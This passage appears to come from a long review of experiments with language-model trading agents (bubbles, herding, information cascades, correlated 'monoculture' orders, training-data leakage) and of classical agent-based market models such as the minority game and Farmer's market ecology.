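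del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes (2025), in *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?*, also found fairly mild behavior. They put GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, as these models were in early 2024, into the share and crop markets of Heemeijer and colleagues. In the share market, GPT-4 soon settled slightly above 60. GPT-3.5 made wide, slow swings and took much longer than people to turn around. In the crop market, people usually reached 60 within ten periods, GPT-4 within 10 to 15 and GPT-3.5 after about 25. Both models followed trends in the share market and not in the crop market, as people do, but their forecasting rules varied less than people's.

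The rules of this share market explain part of the calm. Its traders forecast the next price, whereas those in the 2008 market forecast the price two periods ahead. A trader who expects the last price change to repeat adds it once in this market and twice in the 2008 market, so γ, the strength of the trend rule, is 1 or 2 respectively. The price settles only if γ is below 1.05. If the price has just risen from 60 to 61 and everyone forecasts this way, five periods later it is 63.9 in this market, where the swings slowly fade, and 103.8 in the 2008 market, where a bubble forms.

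The choice of model also matters. GPT-4o Mini and GPT-4.1, which are closer in age to the models in the earlier studies, formed no bubbles in Saxena and colleagues' more demanding market, but GPT-4o Mini was among the worst in Ouyang and Sui's auction. The studies also define "bubble" differently. Ouyang and Sui apply the word to any price above 14, while Saxena and colleagues' threshold would correspond to a price above 70.

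### How far instructions steer the traders

Lopez Lira's *Can Large Language Models Trade?* reports that language models follow their trading instructions even when this loses money, and that whether bubbles form depends on the mix of instructed traders. If prompts strongly influence trading, then results about a model partly reflect the choices of the person who wrote its instructions.

Ouyang and Sui measured this by adding one or more sentences to every trader's instructions to encourage or discourage one of the 20 ideas about bubbles. Without an addition, the average price was 16.96. Encouraging belief in a "new era" raised it to 22.5, and encouraging momentum trading raised it to 22.3. Discouraging extrapolation and pointing traders to the fundamental value lowered it to 14.7. Only four of the 20 encouraging prompts clearly raised the price, while about half of the discouraging ones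 clearly lowered it. Encouraging herding had almost no effect, although Hansen and Lee found in a different experiment that prompts can induce herding (*Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, 2025).

Ouyang and Sui propose that regulators could require stabilizing instructions in commercial trading systems. Their experiment gives limited support for this, because every trader in a market received the same prompt. In a real market, some firms would leave the instruction out. The adaptation of Gemini-3-Flash suggests that joining a bubble can be profitable, in which case following the instruction would mean giving up profit.

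Instructions work less reliably when they describe a personality instead of a way to trade. Li, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency Validation for LLM Agents*, had 32 traders buy and sell five American stocks at their actual 2024 prices, which the traders' orders did not affect. Every ten trading days, each trader saw its own profit, the profit of the opposite style and the share of traders using each style. It then chose whether to switch between fundamental and technical trading. Half the traders had instructions describing a given trait, and the other half did not. Li and colleagues tested four traits:

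- Loss aversion should make traders keep their style after a loss. It did so in all four models.
- Herding should draw traders to the more popular style. The effect was significant only for Qwen2.5 72B.
- Sensitivity to wealth differences should draw them to the more profitable style. The effect was significant only for GPT-4o Mini.
- Sensitivity to mispricing should draw them to fundamental trading when prices are far from value. None of the models showed a significant effect.

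Even the two isolated effects are doubtful, because Li and colleagues ran 16 tests, and about one test in 20 passes the usual significance threshold even when there is no effect. Perhaps the traders did not respond to mispricing because they saw debt and cash flow but no indicator that compared price with value.

The third trait is the mechanism in the Brock and Hommes model. Three of the four language models did not switch this way reliably even when told to. GPT-5 Mini and Gemini-3-Flash did something similar without being told, but they had a much clearer signal, because a forecast of 60 during a bubble earns nothing period after period, while a small difference in profit between two styles is easier to overlook. Whether language models fit the switching formula may therefore depend on the size of the losses as well as on the language model.

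The models' written reasons don't always match these choices. In one GPT-3.5 market that del Rio-Chanona and colleagues examined, the price stopped rising when one trader lowered its forecast by 2.5, even though its written justification predicted a further rise. The researchers attribute the turning point to randomness in the model's output, not to a change of view.

### Models that recognize the experiment

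A language model's training text may include published accounts of these experiments, so the model could repeat what it has read about bubbles instead of responding to the market. Saxena and colleagues checked for this leakage by searching the models' justifications for telltale words and by showing each model the instructions and asking which experiment they came from.

GPT-4.1, GPT-5 Mini, o3 and Gemini-3-Flash identified the 2008 paper. Gemini-2.5-Flash did not, but could describe its main result. The smaller models showed no sign of leakage. When asked how high the bubbles went, the models mostly guessed between 100 and 300, although the real peaks were near 1,000. While trading, Gemini-3-Flash sometimes referred to the price formula, which was not in its instructions. This probably helped it exploit the Qwen3-14B traders, which lacked that knowledge.

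Saxena and colleagues conclude that leakage does not drive their main results. Their argument is convincing for the bubbles, because Qwen3-14B behaved most like people and showed no leakage, and no model reproduced the human prices. It is less convincing for the calm markets. All three models that stayed at or near 60 recognized either the experiment or its result, so they may have recalled that 60 is the correct answer to a well-known test. They could also have easily calculated it by dividing 3 by 0.05. Changing the dividend and the interest rate would separate the two explanations, because a model that only remembers the answer would still forecast 60.

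Ouyang and Sui face a similar question, since textbooks describe both the biases they found and the kind of auction they used. They don't claim to have settled whether the biases are the models' own or copied. They do argue that patterns such as prices rising after an excess of buy orders require many traders and can't come from one model's text. That is true, but traders that had copied all their habits from textbooks could produce the same patterns. Ouyang and Sui's observation that models differ widely is stronger evidence against simple imitation, because most of these models were presumably trained on the same textbooks.

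Leakage is a more serious problem for tests that use real stock prices, because a model may have read what happened next. One of the four models in Li and colleagues' study, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, came out in 2025 and could have encountered the 2024 prices in training. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 80 studies that tested trading agents by the results of their trades. Only 50 reported using test data from a later period than the data used to build the system. Even that precaution is not enough if the underlying language model was trained on text from the test period.

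## How traders come to move together

In the mixed markets of Saxena and colleagues, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini-3-Flash gave up their forecasts of 60 because other traders had moved the price. Traders can also act alike without reacting to each other. If 1,000 traders sell the same share in the same minute, they may be imitating each other, they may think the earlier sellers know something, or each may have asked the same language model about the same news and got the same answer.

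Traders may move together because they imitate one another, draw inferences from one another's orders, or share a model, and the list of orders would look the same in all three cases. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of ways to monitor trading agents, puts agents that herd, collude or fail together into one class of systemic risk. The causes need different remedies, though. Hiding the other traders' orders would stop imitation and inference, both forms of herding, but not the correlated trading that a shared model produces.

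### Imitation

The economist Alan Kirman built a simple model of imitation in 1993, based on an observation about ants. When a colony has two identical food sources, most of the ants use one for a while, and later most use the other, although neither source has changed.

In market terms, each trader is either an optimist or a pessimist. At every step, the program picks one trader at random. With a small probability, this trader changes its opinion on its own. Otherwise it meets another trader and, if they disagree, may adopt the other's opinion.

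Suppose that 80 of 100 traders are optimists and that a meeting between traders who disagree changes the chosen trader's opinion 30% of the time. In each step, the chance that a pessimist becomes an optimist through imitation is 20% × 80/99 × 30%, or 4.8%. The chance that an optimist becomes a pessimist through imitation is 80% × 20/99 × 30%, which is also 4.8%. Imitation therefore favors neither opinion, and the number of optimists drifts at random. Only unprompted changes pull the number back toward an even split, because there are more optimists than pessimists to change their minds.

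The outcome depends on whether the rate of unprompted changes is above or below a threshold, which is the chance of persuasion divided by the number of other traders (0.3% per step in this example). Below it, the crowd is nearly unanimous most of the time and occasionally swings to the opposite opinion without any news. Above it, opinions usually stay mixed. With 1,000 traders, the threshold falls to 0.03%. A rate of unprompted changes that allows one-sided crowds among 100 traders may therefore prevent them among 1,000, which is a weakness in a theory of large markets.

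*Herd behavior and aggregate fluctuations in financial markets* (Cont and Bouchaud, 2000) examines how imitation affects the size of price moves. If many traders buy or sell independently, their orders largely cancel out, and price changes follow a bell curve. In Cont and Bouchaud's model, each pair of traders instead has the same small probability of being linked. Traders who are linked, directly or through others, form a group and place the same order. Each group buys, sells or stays out at random, and the price moves in proportion to the surplus of buyers over sellers.

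The result depends on the average number of links per trader. With 0.5 links, the average trader belongs to a group of two, and with 0.9 links, to a group of ten. Some groups are far larger, and the price jumps when one of them trades. For 1,000 orders per period and 0.9 links, Cont and Bouchaud calculate an excess kurtosis of about 10, which is typical of very active markets over tens of minutes. For 0.5 links, their formula gives less than 0.1. Above one link per trader, a single group contains a sizable share of the market, and its orders cause a crash or a boom.

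Realistic price moves therefore require an average only slightly below one link, and the model doesn't explain why a market would stay there. *The Self-Organized Criticality Paradigm in Economics & Finance* (Bouchaud, 2024) offers an analogy with epidemics. People take precautions while a disease spreads and relax when it recedes, so each case ends up infecting about one other person. It is an open question whether anything similar happens in markets, and Bouchaud accepts that such analogies may be misleading.

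Members of a group can act alike without imitating each other. For example, Cont and Bouchaud suggest that a group could be the clients of one fund manager. The calculation only requires that the members act alike, so it applies equally well to traders who use the same language model.

In the 1999 model of Thomas Lux and Michele Marchesi, traders respond to both other traders' opinions and profit. Trend followers are either optimists or pessimists, and they switch between the two depending on the majority opinion and the recent price trend. As in Brock and Hommes's model, traders also switch between trend following and value investing depending on profit. The survey *Agent-based Models of Financial Markets* calls the model "terribly complicated" compared with Cont and Bouchaud's.

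The earlier example of the simplified price rule shows why this switching matters. With 100 value investors and 100 trend followers, the price of an overpriced share rose another 1%. It would rise 3.5% if 50 of the value investors became trend followers, and fall 1.5% if 50 trend followers became value investors instead. The market is turbulent when there are many trend followers and calms down when there are fewer. In Lux and Marchesi's simulations, returns had fat tails and volatility clustering even though changes in the fundamental value followed a bell curve. However, markets without imitation can also produce both patterns.

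### Information cascades

Copying others can also be a sensible use of information, but in 1992 Abhijit Banerjee and, separately, Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch showed that it can still lead a whole crowd to the wrong choice. The setting used by Hansen and Lee, the Federal Reserve economists, is a convenient example.

An asset is worth either 0 or 100, with equal probability, and its price is fixed at 50. Traders act one after another. Each trader sees the earlier trades and gets a private signal, good or bad, that is right 70% of the time. The first trader gets a good signal, values the asset at 70 and buys. The second trader also gets a good signal. Two good signals make the asset worth 84.5 on average, so this trader buys too.

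The third trader gets a bad signal, but it cancels only one of the two good signals revealed by the earlier purchases. The asset still seems to be worth 70, so the third trader buys anyway. The fourth trader knows that the third would have bought with either signal, so that purchase reveals nothing about the signal. The fourth is in the same position as the third and also buys, as does everyone after that. In this situation, called an information cascade, every trader reasons correctly, but their trades no longer reveal new information about the asset's value.

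If traders follow their own signal when the evidence is evenly balanced, the crowd ends up on the wrong side in 15.5% of cases. If 100 traders pooled their signals instead, the majority would be wrong in fewer than one in 10,000 cases. A cascade is also fragile, because it depends on only two signals however many traders have joined. If a single published report as accurate as a private signal contradicts the crowd, the next trader with a bad signal will sell.

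Cascades are less likely when the price responds to trades. If a dealer, called a market maker, raises the price to 70 after the first purchase, a second trader with a bad signal values the asset at only 50 and sells. Traders then always do best by following their own signals, so every trade adds information.

Cascades can return if the market maker adjusts the price too little after each trade. In one version of the experiment that Hansen and Lee used, the market maker believes there is only a 15% chance that any trader has news, so after two purchases the price is only 57.9. A trader who has a signal knows that there is news and that most of the others probably have it too. Even if the signal is bad, this trader values the asset at 68.6 and buys.

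Cont and Bouchaud object that real orders arrive at the same time rather than in a fixed sequence. They also note that Bikhchandani and colleagues did not think their own model applied to financial markets, because joining a herd becomes more expensive as it grows.

### Language models in a cascade experiment

Marco Cipriani and Antonio Guarino had earlier tested 32 finance professionals in London in this kind of market. Hansen and Lee gave the same task to four language models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Amazon's Nova Pro. Each group had eight traders. Before learning their signal, traders stated what they would do with a good signal and with a bad one, so the researchers could see whether the signal changed their decision.

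When the price fully reflected earlier trades, the language models bought on a good signal and sold on a bad one in 61% of decisions, compared with 46% for the professionals. When the price responded weakly, the figures were 97% and 51%. The models bought or sold regardless of their signal in at most 9% of decisions, compared with about 20% for the professionals.

Hansen and Lee conclude that AI advice could lead to fewer bubbles caused by herding. However, the models' written reasons suggest that they followed their own signals partly because they overlooked the information in other traders' trades. In nearly two thirds of the explanations, the models valued the asset using only their signal, which gives 70 or 30 regardless of what others have done. One trader with a bad signal bought at 15.52 because it valued the asset at 30, even though the price was low because other traders had sold.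 When the price responded weakly, herding would have been more profitable in over a third of the decisions, but the models never herded.

A market can benefit when traders stick to their own signals, because they keep revealing information. But a firm that uses AI to trade wants profit. When Hansen and Lee told the models when herding was optimal, the models herded in 47% of decisions in the weakly responding market, and their expected payoff rose from 3.8 to 15 units of the experiment's currency. Real firms can't give such exact advice, since nobody knows for certain when herding is profitable. More capable models may work it out themselves, as Gemini-3-Flash did when it predicted the forecasts of the traders around it.

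### Acting alike without any influence

The experiment could not show whether language models would trade alike in a real market, because a computer drew a separate signal for each trader. Two funds that give the same news to the same model don't have separate signals. Hansen and Lee call this problem model monoculture and leave it to other research.

Suppose that 100 traders each follow their own signal, which is right 70% of the time. If the signals are independent, about 70 traders choose correctly. If all the signals come from the same model, all 100 traders make the same choice, and it is wrong 30% of the time, about twice as often as in the cascade. This happens without any trader copying another, and every decision would count as rational in the experiment.

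The price would be misleading too. A market maker who mistook the five purchases for five independent opinions would raise the price to 98.6, although the single signal behind them justifies a price of only 70.

Hansen and Lee's results include examples of such shared behavior. In one round, all the Claude 3.5 traders received a bad signal at a price of 30 and chose not to trade, and one explained that the asset was worth exactly 30. In another test, the researchers used red for the good signal and green for the bad one. Claude 3.5 got every decision backwards, selling on good news and buying on bad news. Claude 3.7 was not affected, and Nova Pro mostly was not. A market of Claude 3.5 traders would have leaned toward the wrong side even without herding.

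### How many independent traders there really are

Correlation measures how closely two traders' orders move together, from 0 for unrelated orders to 1 for orders that always move in step. If the order of a single trader has variance σ², the average order of *N* traders whose orders have an average correlation of *c* has the variance

(1 − *c*)σ²/*N* + *c*σ²

The first part shrinks as more traders join, because their individual quirks cancel out. The second part stays the same however many there are. Independent traders would have only the first part, with a variance of σ²/*N*. Comparing the two gives the number of independent traders that would produce the same variance:

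effective number = *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*c*)

| Average correlation | 10 traders | 1,000 traders | 1 million traders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1,000 | 1 million |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

In a large market, the effective number is close to 1/*c*, so even a small correlation matters. If 1,000 independent traders each buy or sell one share at random, buyers and sellers typically differ by about 32 shares. With a correlation of 0.5, the typical difference is about 707 shares, and the price has to move much further to absorb it. The formula describes the typical imbalance but doesn't show how bad the worst days are, especially if traders become more alike in a crisis.

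### How similar language models are

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, estimated how correlated the trading decisions of seven language models are. Each model traded in 64 scenarios that varied in momentum, volatility, analysts' views and the gap between price and fundamental value. The researchers removed the part of each model's orders that a linear response to this gap could explain, and compared the rest. A single model's remaining orders had a variance of 0.021, and averaging over any number of such models could not reduce it below 0.010. The correlation between the models' remaining orders is therefore about 0.5, which makes the seven models equivalent to about two independent ones.

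More capable models were more alike. General ability scores explained about half of the differences in correlation between pairs of models, while coming from the same company made no significant difference. If this is right, using models from several companies offers little protection against traders moving together. But the seven models form only 21 pairs, and each model appears in six of them, so the evidence is weaker than the reported significance suggests.

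The figure of 0.5 may also overstate how similar individual orders would be, because the researchers averaged five answers per scenario, which removed some of the randomness that would make orders differ. The adjustment didn't remove reasonable reactions to momentum or analysts' views, so two models may be similar partly because both read the same facts correctly.

Comparing models' wrong answers avoids this problem, because a question usually has many possible wrong answers. Ross and colleagues cite a study of more than 350 language models by Elliot Kim and others, who found that models agreed on about 60% of incorrect answers. If a question has three wrong options, two models picking among them at random would agree a third of the time.

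Some evidence also comes from whole markets. An earlier version of *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (Henning et al., 2025) reports that language-model traders ended up with more similar wealth than human traders did. This suggests that their strategies varied less, although calm prices can also produce similar wealth, because they leave traders little to gain or lose.

### When the shared view is right and when it is wrong

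Similar traders can also improve a market. Ross and colleagues built a market in which the fundamental value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. Copies of one language model, which saw an estimate of the fundamental value, traded alongside noise traders. As the researchers replaced more of the noise traders with language models, the price followed the fundamental value more closely. This was true of all three models they tried.

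Every trader then received eight comments in each round, all claiming that the estimate was 25–30% too high. A trader who believed them would treat a value of 120 as about 90 and sell at a price of 100, although the share was underpriced. When all the traders were language models, the price was on average five to seven times as far from the fundamental value as in a market of noise traders alone. Orders pushed the price in the right direction 68% of the time for Gemini, 54% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 42% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, compared with 100% for all three when the comments were neutral.

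The comments also told the traders to use the lower estimate, so the experiment partly measures the obedience to instructions that Lopez Lira found. Each market contained copies of only one model, so the result does not show how a mixture of models would behave. But it shows that the traders' similarity helps when their information is right and does harm when it is wrong, whereas the frequent mistakes of noise traders mostly cancel out.

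### Traders who talk to each other

Other experiments let language-model traders exchange messages, which makes imitation possible again. In an example from Lopez Lira's presentation of the trading simulation, two "influencers" posted messages to four "herd followers", two value investors and a contrarian. The share was worth 28 and started at that price. The influencers called it undervalued, the followers bought and repeated the claim, and the price rose to 30.80. After the value investors had sold near the top, the influencers called the share overvalued and the price fell. The influencers wrote in their private notes that they wanted to move the others. Because the experimenter had assigned the roles, the example shows that language models can act out a herd, but not whether they would form one unprompted.

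Lopez Lira's paper also warns that traders built on similar models and given similar prompts could trade alike and destabilize a market. This is plausible, but the paper does not measure how correlated the traders' orders were.

In *TwinMarket*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave 100 copies of GPT-4o investor profiles based on data from a Chinese investment forum and let them trade ten stock indices over five simulated months. The traders read news and posted on a forum, where they mainly saw posts by others with similar trading habits. The researchers scored each trader's optimism daily. Optimism led to buying, which raised prices and made the traders more optimistic, until prices fell sharply.

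To test how information spreads, Yang and colleagues sent the most important news to the best-connected traders, and in a second run replaced some of it with alarming rumors. Traders exposed to the rumors became more pessimistic, and prices fell. The ratio of sell orders to buy orders rose from 0.495 in the normal run to 0.997 in the rumor run. Yang and colleagues describe this as panic selling, but traders had only gone from buying about twice as often as they sold to doing both about equally often.

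It is hard to tell how much of this was imitation, because all the traders were copies of one model and might have reacted to the rumors in the same way without the forum. The comparison changed the news but kept the forum in both runs. Repeating the rumor run with the forum switched off would separate the forum's effect from the traders' shared reactions, since any remaining similarity would have to come from the shared model, the shared news or the price.

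The researchers also ran the market with 1,000 traders, but for that run they mainly report that the simulated index followed a path similar to the real one. The evidence that optimism and rumors spread comes from the run with 100 traders.

Adding more simulated traders doesn't necessarily make such a simulation better. In *Shared Perception, Individual Decisions*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2026) reran an adapted version of TwinMarket with 50, 100 and 500 small investors, using a different language model. The gap between the simulated and real index was smallest with 100 investors, and the model had to process ten times as much text with 500 investors as with 50. The test covered only six trading days, so it is weak evidence about the best number of traders.

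Cao and colleagues' own simulation avoids this cost by having the language model read the news once for each type of investor. All investors of that type share the model's interpretation. Fixed rules add small individual errors to it and turn it into orders that depend on each investor's holdings and risk tolerance. Going from 50 to 1,000 small investors therefore requires no additional readings. A company that advises many clients could save money in the same way, and its clients would then start from the same opinion without seeing each other's trades.

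## How trading strategies compete and depend on one another

In the experiment by Ross and colleagues, traders who shared an accurate estimate of the fundamental value kept the price close to that value. The estimate stayed accurate however many traders used it, because the fundamental value did not depend on their orders. But many trading opportunities shrink as more traders use them. A fund that knows a share will rise tomorrow can profit by buying today, but if every fund knows, their buying raises the price today and removes the profit. A strategy's profit and its effect on the price therefore depend on how much money follows it and which other strategies are in the market.

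### A forecast that defeats itself

Arthur (1994), in *Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality*, reduced the difficulty to one weekly decision. A hundred people want to hear the music at El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe, but only if fewer than 60 of them come. They can't consult each other, and they know only how many came in past weeks. If they all make the same forecast, it will be wrong, because everyone goes when they expect a quiet evening and nobody goes when they expect a crowd.

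In Arthur's simulation, each person received 6, 12 or 23 simple forecasting rules at random from a shared pool and always acted on the one that had recently been most accurate. Suppose 35 people came last week and 76 came five weeks ago. Someone whose best rule is "the same as last week" expects 35 and goes, while someone relying on "the same as five weeks ago" expects 76 and stays home.

Attendance kept fluctuating, but its average settled at 60 in all the experiments. On average, 40% of the rules in use predicted more than 60 people and 60% predicted fewer, although people kept changing rules. This split tends to restore itself. If 70% of the rules in use predicted a crowd for a while, only about 30 people would come, rules that predict about 30 would look most accurate, and more people would start going. Regular cycles also disappeared, because people who expected a crowd every third week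 stayed home that week.

The balance requires people to have different rules. Arthur points out that if everyone had the same set, they would all rank the rules the same way and act on the same one, so the bar would be either empty or full.

### The minority game

*Emergence of Cooperation and Organization in an Evolutionary Game*, a 1997 paper by the physicists Challet and Zhang, turned the bar problem into a game that is easier to analyze. An odd number of players each choose one of two sides, such as buying and selling, and the players on the less popular side win. They know only which side won in the last few rounds. A strategy is a table that names a side for every possible recent history. If players remember three rounds, there are eight histories, from "buy, buy, buy" to "sell, sell, sell". Each player draws a few strategies at random before the game, keeps a score for each, and uses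 the one with the highest score.

Suppose five players have two strategies each, and the last three winning sides were buy, buy and sell. The table shows what each strategy recommends after this history. A strategy gains a point if it recommended the winning side and loses one if it didn't, whether or not the player used it.

| Player | Strategy in use (score) | Other strategy (score) | New scores |
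|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | buy (5) | buy (2) | 4 and 1 |
| 2 | buy (6) | sell (1) | 5 and 2 |
| 3 | buy (4) | sell (3) | 3 and 4 |
| 4 | sell (5) | buy (2) | 6 and 1 |
| 5 | sell (3) | sell (0) | 4 and 1 |

Three players buy and two sell, so the sellers win. Player 3's other strategy now has the higher score, so player 3 switches to it. If the same history comes up again before anyone switches again, players 3, 4 and 5 will sell and the buyers will win. Anyone who had learned that selling wins after this history would then lose.

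Whether past results help predict the next winning side depends on the number of players and the number of histories they can tell apart. *Minority Games* (Yeung and Zhang, 2008) reports that when each player has two strategies, the game is predictable only if the number of histories is more than about 0.337 times the number of players. With 101 players and a memory of five rounds, there are 32 histories, or 0.32 per player. Each side wins about equally often after every history, so the game is unpredictable. With a memory of six rounds, there are 64 histories, or 0.63 per player, and some histories favor one side. If memory stays at five rounds and the number of players grows, the game stops being predictable at about 95 players.

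The two sides can be unequal even when the game is unpredictable. When there are very few histories per player, the sides are more unequal than if everyone had tossed a coin, because many players have the same or similar strategies and change sides together. Physicists call this a herd effect, but it is closer to the correlated trading of the previous section, because the players don't influence one another's choices directly. As with correlated trading, the typical imbalance grows in proportion to the number of players instead of its square root. With very many histories per player, the imbalance is about what coin tosses would produce. The sides are most evenly balanced near the threshold, where selfish players share the winnings better than they would by chance, without any agreement.

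Challet and Zhang also let the population evolve by regularly replacing the worst player with a copy of the best. When they sometimes replaced one of the copy's strategies with a new random one, the imbalances shrank over time. When the copies were exact, the whole population eventually descended from one player, whose strategies had succeeded among players who used different ones, and the imbalances became enormous.

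Bouchaud uses the game to explain why real markets might stay close to a threshold at which small disturbances have large effects. When prices are predictable, profits attract new traders until there are too many. The average trader then loses money after trading costs, and some leave. Cont and Bouchaud's model of linked traders had no such explanation. In support of Bouchaud's explanation, Yeung and Zhang report that versions of the game in which players may sit out a round produce fat tails and volatility clustering near the threshold.

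The comparison with other artificial markets is less certain. A footnote in *The Structure of Adaptive Competition in Minority Games* suggests that the calm and turbulent regimes of the Santa Fe market might reflect the same threshold, but Ehrentreich later found that a faulty mutation step had caused much of the difference between the two regimes.

### The profit and capacity of a strategy

Players in the minority game win only by doing the opposite of most others at the same moment. Real traders can also make money by doing what the majority will do a little later. The physicist J. Doyne Farmer, who had worked at a trading firm, included both in a theory of markets as ecologies of strategies. Farmer, in *Market force, ecology, and evolution*, uses a price-impact rule:

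change in the logarithm of the price = net orders / λ + effect of news

For small changes, the left side is nearly the percentage change in price. λ measures the market's liquidity, or capacity to absorb orders. If λ is $100 million, net purchases of $1 million raise the price by about 1%. A market maker trades against the surplus orders.

Suppose a fund knows that another buyer will raise the price by 3% tomorrow, so it buys today and sells right after the rise. If the price starts at 100 and the fund spends $1 million, its purchase raises the price to 101, the other buyer raises it to 104, and the fund's sale lowers it to 103. The fund has bought at 101 and sold at 103. The table shows the results for larger orders, with all price changes measured from 100.

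| Fund's order | Buys at | Sells at | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 101 | 103 | $20,000 |
| $1.5 million | 101.5 | 103 | $22,500 |
| $2 million | 102 | 103 | $20,000 |
| $3 million | 103 | 103 | $0 |

The strategy's capacity is the amount of capital at which profit is highest, which is $1.5 million in this example. A fund that stops there leaves half of the 3% rise in place, so the market remains partly predictable. A fund that keeps reinvesting its profits until they reach zero eliminates the original pattern, but the price now rises a day earlier. Farmer writes from experience that even the best traders struggle to estimate how much capital a strategy can take, and can easily be wrong by a factor of two. In this example, a fund that invested twice the strategy's capacity would make no profit.

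When more funds discover the pattern, they order more in total and earn less together. If two funds discover it and each chooses the order that is best for itself, they order $1 million each and earn $20,000 together. Ten funds would order about $270,000 each and earn about $7,400 together, although they could have shared $22,500 by agreeing to order less. Farmer compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, and Joshi and colleagues made the same comparison for technical trading.

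Farmer's general formula gives the average profit that one strategy makes because another is in the market:

profit of *j* from *i* = size of *i* × size of *j* × (*A* − *B*) / λ

The sizes measure how much each strategy's holdings vary. *A* is the correlation between what *j* holds now and what *i* will hold in the next period, and *B* is the correlation between what they hold now. Strategy *j* gains if it anticipates *i* and loses if it does the same thing at the same time. A strategy is perfectly correlated with itself, so when *i* and *j* are the same strategy, *B* is 1 and the strategy's effect on its own profit can't be positive. Farmer uses this to reject the common belief that trend followers benefit when others follow the same trend. Trend followers benefit from people who buy after them, but people who use the same rule buy at the same time.

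Two strategies can therefore harm each other, help each other, or be predator and prey, where one gains from the other's presence and the other loses. These relationships affect how fast each strategy's capital grows:

change in capital = *a* × last profit + γ

The reinvestment rate *a* is above 1 if good results attract outside investors. The second term, γ, is money that arrives for reasons other than profit, for example from a company that trades to reduce a risk. Since each strategy's profit depends on the capital behind all the others, the equations for all strategies together have the same form as the Lotka-Volterra equations that biologists use for populations of predators and prey, with capital in place of the number of animals. In Farmer's market, traders as a group lose money to the market maker, so the system can last only if dividends or traders with aims other than profit keep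 bringing money in. Farmer compares such traders to plants and speculators to animals.

### Why value investing may leave the price wrong

Farmer shows that value investors may not push the price to the fundamental value, even if they all agree on what that value is. This is because the value of a share determines how many shares they want to hold, while the price moves only when they place orders.

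Suppose each investor's holding is proportional to how far the price is below value. The share's value jumps by 10%, and the investors have enough capital that their first purchases raise the price by 5%. The gap between price and value is now 5%, so they want to hold half as much. They sell the rest, and the price falls to 2.5% above where it started. The gap is then 7.5%, so they buy again. After a few more rounds, the price settles 3.3% above its starting point, although the share is worth 10% more. The investors stop trading because they already hold as much as they want at the remaining gap of 6.7%. If the value keeps changing at random, the gap can grow without limit in a market that contains only these investors and the market maker.

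An investor could bring the price up to value by buying until the two were equal, but there would be no limit on how much the investor might have to hold, and real investors have to limit their risk. Farmer found that a more realistic rule works. Investors buy only when the price is far below value, to save trading costs, and sell only after it has risen slightly above value, so their sales push it back toward value. Even so, the price in the simulations could stay on one side of value for thousands of periods.

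With Shareen Joshi, Farmer simulated 1,200 value investors of this kind and 1,200 trend followers, using the dividends of large American companies from 1889 to 1984 as the measure of value. The simulated price stayed above or below value for years or decades, much as the real price did, and daily returns had fat tails, with an excess kurtosis of about 9. The simulation also matched the volatility of real prices and their lack of short-term trends, but this is weak evidence for the model because Farmer chose the settings to produce that match. The fat tails and persistent price errors are better evidence because he did not choose the settings to produce them.

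### Three strategies over two hundred years

Under Farmer's rule, the effects of strategies on one another add up pair by pair. This is convenient but may hide more complicated effects. In *How Market Ecology Explains Market Malfunction*, Scholl, Calinescu and Farmer (2020) replaced it with a market-clearing rule. Their market has a bond that pays 1% a year and a stock whose dividend changes daily. Three funds trade the stock, and each represents everyone who uses its strategy.

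- Value investors estimate the stock's value from past dividends, and may hold more stock than their own capital could buy.
- Trend followers have something to exploit because changes in the dividend tend to continue slightly, which value investors ignore.
- Noise traders hold amounts that vary at random, with a weak pull toward value so that their holdings don't drift forever.

The researchers first kept each fund's wealth constant and repeated the simulation with many different divisions of wealth. Each strategy tended to earn the most when it held a small share of the wealth. When noise traders had 43% of the wealth, value investors 34% and trend followers 23%, all three earned 2.05% a year, about as much as holding the stock.

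The table shows how returns would change from this balance point if one strategy's share of the wealth grew by ten percentage points. It assumes the effects Scholl and colleagues measured for small changes also hold for a change this large.

| Change in the return of | If noise traders grow | If value investors grow | If trend followers grow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise traders | −0.09 points | +0.09 | +0.08 |
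| Value investors | +2.66 | −1.06 | +2.24 |
| Trend followers | +1.11 | +1.52 | −1.93 |

Every strategy earns less when more money follows it, but some are much more sensitive than others. Gaining another ten percentage points of total wealth would eliminate nearly all of trend followers' return but hardly affect noise traders. Every strategy also gains when either of the others grows, which surprised the researchers. They attribute this to price errors that arise whenever the market moves away from its balance point, which the other two strategies can profit from.

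The relationships between strategies change with how wealth is divided among them. When value investors hold 55% of the wealth, trend followers become their predators, because trend followers still gain when value investors grow, but value investors lose when trend followers grow.

Scholl and colleagues removed one strategy at a time and measured how much the others' returns fell, to find out which strategies depend on which. At the balance point, value investors profit from the errors of noise traders, and trend followers profit from the trends that value investors create. When trend followers have 80% of the wealth, noise traders then profit from the volatility that trend followers cause, so the dependence becomes circular.

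### The slow approach to an efficient market

When the researchers let the funds reinvest their profits, the average path from most starting points led to the balance point, but individual runs rarely followed that path. After 200 simulated years, the division of wealth was often more than 20 percentage points from the balance point, and large shifts took longer than a century.

Noise in the returns explains the delay. Investors can only move money to the better strategy once they can tell which one is better, and that takes about (*s* / *d*)² years, where *s* is the number of standard deviations of certainty they want and *d* is the strategy's advantage in its ratio of yearly return to risk. Farmer had applied the same reasoning to a good new strategy with an advantage of 1. Such a strategy takes four years to recognize with two standard deviations of certainty, and another 30 to grow from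 $1 million to $1 billion at 25% a year. If the advantage is only 0.1, which would be a 20% improvement on holding American stocks, recognizing it takes 400 years. As the returns of different strategies converge, investors have less information to guide them in moving money.

Scholl and colleagues made money move faster by raising the reinvestment rate from 0.1 to 3, but this barely changed the time needed to approach the long-run pattern. At a rate of 5, one of the funds almost always went bankrupt.

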